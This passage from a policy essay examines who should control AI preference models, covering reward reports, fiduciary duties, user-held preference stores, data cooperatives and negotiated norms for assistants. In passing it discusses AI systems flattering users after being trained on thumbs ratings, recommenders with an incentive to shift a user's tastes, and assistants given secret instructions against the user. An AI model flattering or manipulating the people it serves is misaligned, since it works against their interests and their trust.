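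The Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing concentrated influence, because it covers a ranking's effects on society as well as on each user. If a platform quietly buried a candidate's posts, the yearly audit or a researcher with access to the data might reveal it. But the platform writes the first assessment of its own risks. The Act also fits an assistant's private advice less well, because it was designed for platforms and search engines.

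### Reward reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company keep a report of what its system optimises, which other measures the company considered, what feedback the system receives and why the company thought these choices appropriate. The company would also specify in advance what would trigger a revision, such as an unexpected result after launch, and would update the report as the system and its surroundings changed. Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use these reports, and courts to be able to rely on them.

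The proposal addresses a weakness in rules that test only a system's outputs. With reinforcement learning, much of the risk comes from how designers define the task, including how far ahead the software looks. In the celebrity feud example, the software had an incentive to change Alice's taste only if it looked at least three days ahead. A regulator who examined a sample of her posts would probably miss that incentive, but a reward report would include the time horizon.

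A report on Facebook's 2018 change would have listed how many points each reaction earned and, ideally, why. A report on the GPT-4o update would have recorded that OpenAI was adding users' thumbs ratings as a reward, which might have prompted someone to ask for a test for flattery. The companies might not have acted on the answer, since Facebook kept much of its ranking for years despite its own researchers' warnings.

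Reward reports also don't limit what a company may optimise, so a company could openly state that it maximises purchases and keep doing so. If companies write the reports, they may describe a proxy in flattering terms, as Facebook did with "meaningful social interactions". The reports would be more useful if auditors could compare them with the code and experiments, which the Digital Services Act already allows for the largest platforms in Europe.

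### The cost to useful personalisation

Companies often object that privacy rules make services worse, and there is evidence that the rules have drawbacks. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that after European countries introduced privacy rules that predated the GDPR, online adverts there became about 65% less effective at changing what people said they intended to buy. Rebecca Janssen and co-authors estimated in 2022 that the GDPR led to the exit of about a third of the apps in Google's store and halved the number of new ones.

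The first result measures a loss to advertisers, and some users may be glad that adverts influence them less. The second is more worrying for users, because some of the missing apps would have been good. Rules with fixed costs also tend to hurt small companies most, which could leave large companies with more influence.

Some kinds of rules burden users much more than others. If Alice prefers the ranked feed, she loses nothing by also having the option of an unprofiled one. Making the unprofiled feed the default would affect many more people, and in the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. An agent that had to confirm every purchase would also be much less useful, which is a good reason for the Digital Fairness Act to let people choose.

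Some rules may even encourage people to use personalisation. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that increased their earnings but required personal data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm and cost them money later. Others faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak. When people knew the risk was 30%, about half chose the assistant in either case. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer chose it if the loss would come from a leak. People also offered to pay more for a label showing whether an assistant was safe than they could expect to gain from it.

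The sums were small, at 50 coins to the dollar, and real companies can seldom state the chance of a leak so precisely. But if vague risks put people off, a rule requiring companies to disclose how they use personal data could bring careful companies more customers.

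## Who else could control preference models

Most existing rules leave the company holding its preference models and choosing what to use them for. Four proposals would change at least one of these:

| Proposal | Who holds the model | Who sets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | The company | The company, within its users' interests |
| User-held preferences, outside feeds and personal agents | The user, or a service the user picks | The user |
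| Collective governance | A cooperative, trust or public body | Its members or their representatives |
| Negotiated norms | Usually the company | The people an assistant affects, by agreeing on rules for its role |

None of them would make preferences easier to infer, since behaviour fits many different preferences whoever holds the model.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to book a week away for herself, Ben, Chloe and Dan. It finds a beach resort for €900 each and a lakeside cabin for €400 each. It infers from Ben's old holiday photos that he would like the resort, but he never agreed to let it use them. He has also just lost his job and told nobody. The company behind the assistant earns a 5% commission, which comes to €180 for the resort and €80 for the cabin.

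### A duty of loyalty

The law treats lawyers, doctors and accountants as fiduciaries, people who hold something valuable for someone else and must manage it in that person's interest. They may not use what they learn about clients against them. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) proposed similar duties for online services that people trust with personal information. A company would keep its model but could not use it against its users, even if it had never promised not to.

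The duty would depend on how much people trust and rely on a service, so it could cover a small company that offers an intimate assistant. Balkin expected it to survive the free speech challenges that limit other American rules on platforms. A lawyer has no general right to publish a client's secrets, although a stranger who learned them might have that right.

Governments could impose a fiduciary duty on companies or encourage them to accept one. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital* (2016) favoured incentives, and Balkin had earlier suggested tax breaks and legal immunities. Governments have done neither on any significant scale, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not yet extend to conversational AI. A New Jersey bill would go part of the way towards such a duty by restricting the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling (Giella, 2026,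 *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). In mid-November the bill was still in committee.

Fiduciaries owe a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the two duties in a way that matches the objections from error and influence. A company that trains an assistant on satisfaction ratings is using an imperfect proxy for users' interests, so the first question is whether it was careful enough. If the company lets its interest in engagement shape the assistant at users' expense, it has a conflict of interest and breaches its duty of loyalty, even if it harms nobody.

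In the holiday example, a duty of loyalty would require the company to disclose its commission or give it up, even if the friends would have loved the resort. The mistake about Ben is harder to deal with. A duty of care requires reasonable effort, so the company might be liable if its assistant never asked about budgets, but not for every wrong guess. The duty is owed to users, and Ben may not be one. If he is, and he has told his own assistant about his job, the company owes him confidentiality and Alice good advice, a conflict that lawyers with two clients also face.

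Khan and Pozen, the best-known critics, reject the comparison with doctors in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends. Facebook's directors also owe duties to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. They think the company has little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers pay. They fear the proposal would distract lawmakers from Facebook's business model and market dominance, which they consider the main source of many of the harms.

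In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replies that directors would face no legal conflict. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to act within the law, and a director who deliberately ignored a company's duty to users could be liable even if profits rose. This seems right, since minimum wage laws also cost shareholders money and directors still have to comply with them. But a company could obey a vague duty while interpreting it as narrowly as possible.

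Tuch cites finance as a field where fiduciary duties work despite conflicts of interest. Robo-advisors, programs that choose investments for people, have a mixed record. They must meet fiduciary or similar standards in the United States and Europe, and they gave people with small savings cheap, diversified investments. But Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite audits that found some questions about customers' attitudes to risk had no observable effect on the risk category the software chose. Many platforms also made money from affiliated funds or by paying below-market interest on customers' spare cash. A duty of loyalty would probably stop an assistant from booking the resort just for the commission, but it would be less effective against a company that chose its questions and default settings to suit itself.

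*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company can give an assistant secret instructions that conflict with the user's, so outsiders would also have to check whether assistants were loyal. The duty of loyalty would still leave each of the largest companies with models of a billion people.

### Preferences that users hold

Alice could instead keep her own record of what she wants and share parts of it with the services she uses. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called the Human Context Protocol. Alice's preferences would be sentences in ordinary language, such as "I like quiet places and won't pay more than €600 for a week". Any assistant she authorised could read the relevant ones, and she could withdraw permission later.

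Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* proposes a server between the assistant and Alice's preference store. The server would provide three tools, to define how the preferences are organised, search them and update them. A related design, in Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), adds a log of who read what and a filter that releases only what a task requires, so a travel assistant would get Alice's budget but not her medical notes. The store would also keep her own statements separate from a model's inferences about her, so that she could see and correct both.

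Earlier personal data stores, often called pods, struggled. They let people control who could read their files, but people had to host them or find a host and keep adding information, and few services supported them. Stanford HAI argues that language models make this easier because people can state preferences in conversation and software can use them without a special format. *me.md*, an open project for such files, recommends keeping them short: "A small and true file is better than a large and speculative one."

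Written preferences would make it easier to switch assistants, which would reduce a company's power. They would also give Ben a better way to take part in the holiday. His assistant could tell Alice's that his limit is €450 without saying why, and neither assistant would need his photos. This arrangement handles consent and error well as long as Ben has such an assistant and has updated his limit since he lost his job.

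But a file of stated preferences has the same weakness as a survey, because it may record how Alice sees herself instead of what she wants. She can correct a sentence she notices is wrong, but not a mistaken belief about herself that she doesn't recognize. If she withdrew permission, a company could no longer read her file, but this wouldn't erase what it had already learned.

To limit this, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that an agent may use data only for the task the user requested. Using the data to infer a user's traits for personalised recommendations, or to train a model, would need explicit permission. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which the AI runs inside a private data environment that only the user can access. This would keep Alice's history from the company, although she would still have to give the hotel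 her arrival date.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies best placed to build such a system also gain the most from keeping people's data where it is. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) found that no standard had emerged for what an AI memory service should share or how it should ask for consent.

### Outside feeds and agents

Alice could also leave her data on a platform and let someone else do the ranking. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and co-authors proposed that platforms let outside companies rank their feeds, so that users could choose among those companies. The social network Bluesky already lets anyone build a feed that others can use, and by early 2024 its users had made more than 25,000. This approach deals directly with concentrated influence, because Alice could change the ranking without leaving her friends behind. It would not correct systematic errors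 if every feed she could choose from ranked posts by clicks.

An outside feed also has to read what a user's friends post, and they may not have agreed to this. Facebook once let apps collect data about users' friends. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and through them its developer obtained data on up to 87 million people, some of which went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Rules that prevent a repeat also make it harder for honest developers to build outside feeds.

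Many people use tools that take little effort and work immediately. Adblock Plus had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, according to an estimate cited by Gamba and colleagues. Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) reports that millions of people use OpenClaw and other open-source agent tools, which give them more control over the information their AI uses. Use of feed settings varies. Almost nobody used Facebook's option to rank particular friends higher, but 24% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed.

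Some controls may be unpopular because they do little. Mozilla found in 2022 that pressing "Not interested" on YouTube prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. People also tend to keep default settings when money is at stake. Gamba and colleagues cite robo-advisor customers who had held only shares but kept the default, which put half their money in shares.

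Even popular tools depend on what a platform allows. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of extensions for its Chrome browser. Ad blockers could previously inspect and cancel each request for content as it was made. Under the new system they had to supply their rules in advance, and Chrome limited the number. Google gave security and speed as its reasons, but it is also the largest seller of the adverts these tools block. Developers disagree about how much blocking suffered. The ad blocker uBlock Origin kept all its functions on Firefox, so Chrome users who wanted them had to switch browsers.

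Browser extensions that rearrange feeds, such as *Compass*, are weaker still. Gamba and colleagues point out that these extensions work on the list the platform has already assembled, and have no access to the posts it rejected or the goal its ranking was optimising for.

Personal AI agents could face similar limits. Most connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to a new foundation. Anyone can propose changes to it and run their own software. But the foundation's governing board consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, with no seats for users' organisations. Most people also use agents that a company hosts, and the company decides which services an agent may contact. Even if Alice's assistant always acted in her interest, it might be unable to reach a small cabin-rental website or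 the server where Ben keeps his preferences.

This warning is based on four older technologies, and Gamba and colleagues say the rules for agents can still change. The August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent also made it harder for platforms to block such agents.

The history of spam filters complicates the case for user control. Volunteers once ran public lists of spammers, and people could argue openly about who belonged on them. Large email providers replaced these lists with private software trained on their customers' messages. Far less spam now reaches people's inboxes, but senders often can't find out why their mail disappears or challenge the decision in public. Users got more accurate filtering but lost influence over it. Most would probably accept that trade-off for spam, where they agree on what they don't want, but it is less attractive for a feed that chooses political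 news.

### Groups that govern shared data

If Ben shares his holiday history, a company can learn something about Alice from it, however carefully she guards her own data. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in 2021 that the law should treat this as the normal case. In her terms, data create a vertical relation between a person and the company that collects the data, and a horizontal relation between that person and everyone who resembles them. Consent and ownership cover only the vertical relation. Viljoen therefore wants the people affected to decide together what companies may collect and for what purposes. They might forbid something that most individuals would accept for a small payment, or allow a public project that needs data from everyone.

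A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each. In a data trust, trustees manage data under a legal duty to the people it comes from. The Swiss non-profit cooperative MIDATA, founded in 2015, stores people's health data and lets them contribute to research, including a study in which several thousand people recorded their pollen allergy symptoms. MIDATA follows Viljoen's approach only partly, because members vote on how the cooperative is run but each person decides which studies may use their data.

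Bargaining together could prevent the harmful sales in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Alice and Ben each accepted €2.75 for a loss of privacy worth €5.95. If they bargained as a pair, they would refuse any price below €5.95 each. The information was worth less than that to the company, so no sale would take place. But if the information were worth €8 per person, perhaps because it helped to develop a medicine, they could sell it for €7 each and everyone would gain.

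A cooperative can do this only if it includes enough of the people whose data are informative. If Alice joins but most of the people like her do not, the company can use their data and ignore her. If members rarely vote, they may also have little control over the cooperative's managers, who would then hold the kind of models that people feared companies would have.

EasyList, a public list of rules for blocking adverts, shows that groups can govern software on a large scale, although it contains no personal data. A few volunteers maintain it, anyone can suggest changes, and people who disagree can copy the list and run their own version. But researchers found that about 90% of its rules for blocking content went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could last for months. Gamba and colleagues attribute its success partly to the fact that anyone can see which web addresses supply adverts.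 The information needed to correct Alice's feed, however, is inside the platform, so a group would first need a legal right to see it.

The four friends could similarly agree on what information the assistant may use for their holiday and then vote. They would discover the mistake at once if Ben spoke up, but if he was too embarrassed, they might vote three to one for the resort. A cooperative with a million members could protect him better with a general rule, such as a ban on inferring what people can afford from their photos. The cooperative could not choose between a beach and a lake for the friends, so it would still need an assistant with some information about the four of them.

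### Norms for an assistant's role

In a 2022 talk, the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan proposed that AI systems should follow negotiated norms for their role instead of maximising the preferences they infer. An accountant, for example, can serve clients well without knowing everything they want from life, because both sides know roughly what accountants should and should not do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Tan wrote with Micah Carroll and others, argues that an AI assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in its behaviour should help to negotiate those standards.

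One reason for this approach is that preferences often depend on norms. Ben may say he prefers the resort only because he expects his friends to be annoyed if he objects. A model that assumes his choice reflects his tastes will miss this. In 2024 Ninell Oldenburg and Tan used simulations to test an alternative in which agents explained each other's behaviour by both individual desires and shared rules. Newcomers could learn the rules by watching the others.

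For an assistant that organises group holidays, the norms might be:

- Ask each traveller privately for a maximum price, and stay below the lowest.
- Use information about a traveller only if that person supplied it for the trip.
- Disclose any commission.
- Pay for nothing until everyone has agreed.

If Ben gave a limit of €450, the assistant would choose the cabin without having to work out why he chose that limit. The norms also build in his consent. It would be much easier for an auditor to check whether the assistant had asked everyone than whether it had correctly inferred what they wanted. The company would still hold the model but would have less freedom in how to use it.

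Norms can also protect people outside the group. While the friends decide, their assistant could reserve free-cancellation rooms at ten hotels. This would suit all four friends, but if every assistant did it, hotels would look full while many rooms stood empty. Tan suggests that an AI system could reject such behaviour by working out what would happen if everyone did the same. It could consider only how the friends would fare in that case, without a model of what hotel owners or other guests prefer.

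A commenter on the talk objected that following norms well requires much the same knowledge as learning human values. Tan had distinguished following a rule literally, following it with its unspoken terms, and following its purpose, which may mean changing the rule. The commenter thought that anything short of following the purpose would go badly. If Dan types €45 when he means €450, an assistant that follows the first rule literally will cancel the holiday or book a campsite. If Ben replies that anything is fine, the assistant has to know that people sometimes say this because they are embarrassed.

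Tan replied that an assistant needs only the norms of its role, including the implied ones, and can ask when it is unsure what they require. The commenter seems right that this takes a good understanding of people, but that understanding can be general. An assistant can know that people are often embarrassed about money without having seen Ben's bank account or photos. This approach could therefore reduce the personal data a company needs, even if it doesn't make the assistant much simpler to build.

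The same commenter raised a harder problem, which is that people's norms evolved for people. A norm that permits haggling works well enough when a human organiser might haggle with three hotels, but an assistant could haggle with three thousand at once. Negotiators would have to keep revising the norms as assistants became more capable, and existing norms may already be unjust.

It is also unclear who should negotiate. Another commenter pointed out that if a simple majority decides, 60% of people could adopt norms that exploit the other 40%. Requiring everyone to agree, however, might never produce any norms. Sydney Levine, Tan and others (2025) later proposed that AI systems approximate what the affected people would agree to, using simple rules in ordinary cases and more careful reasoning when it is worth the effort. This is more practical than consulting everyone about every holiday, but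 the assistant's estimate of an agreement would replace a real one, and that estimate could also be systematically wrong.

Companies already consult people when training chatbots, but usually don't give them a binding say. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that people who rate answers could have. They can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, and the designers may then overrule them at will. They can provide evidence, for example about what the public finds offensive. Or they can have authority, which gives the company a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne argues that authority requires a random or representative group, and probably also the company's consent.

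In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respecting disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. The participants influenced the product, but Anthropic decided which of their principles to adopt.
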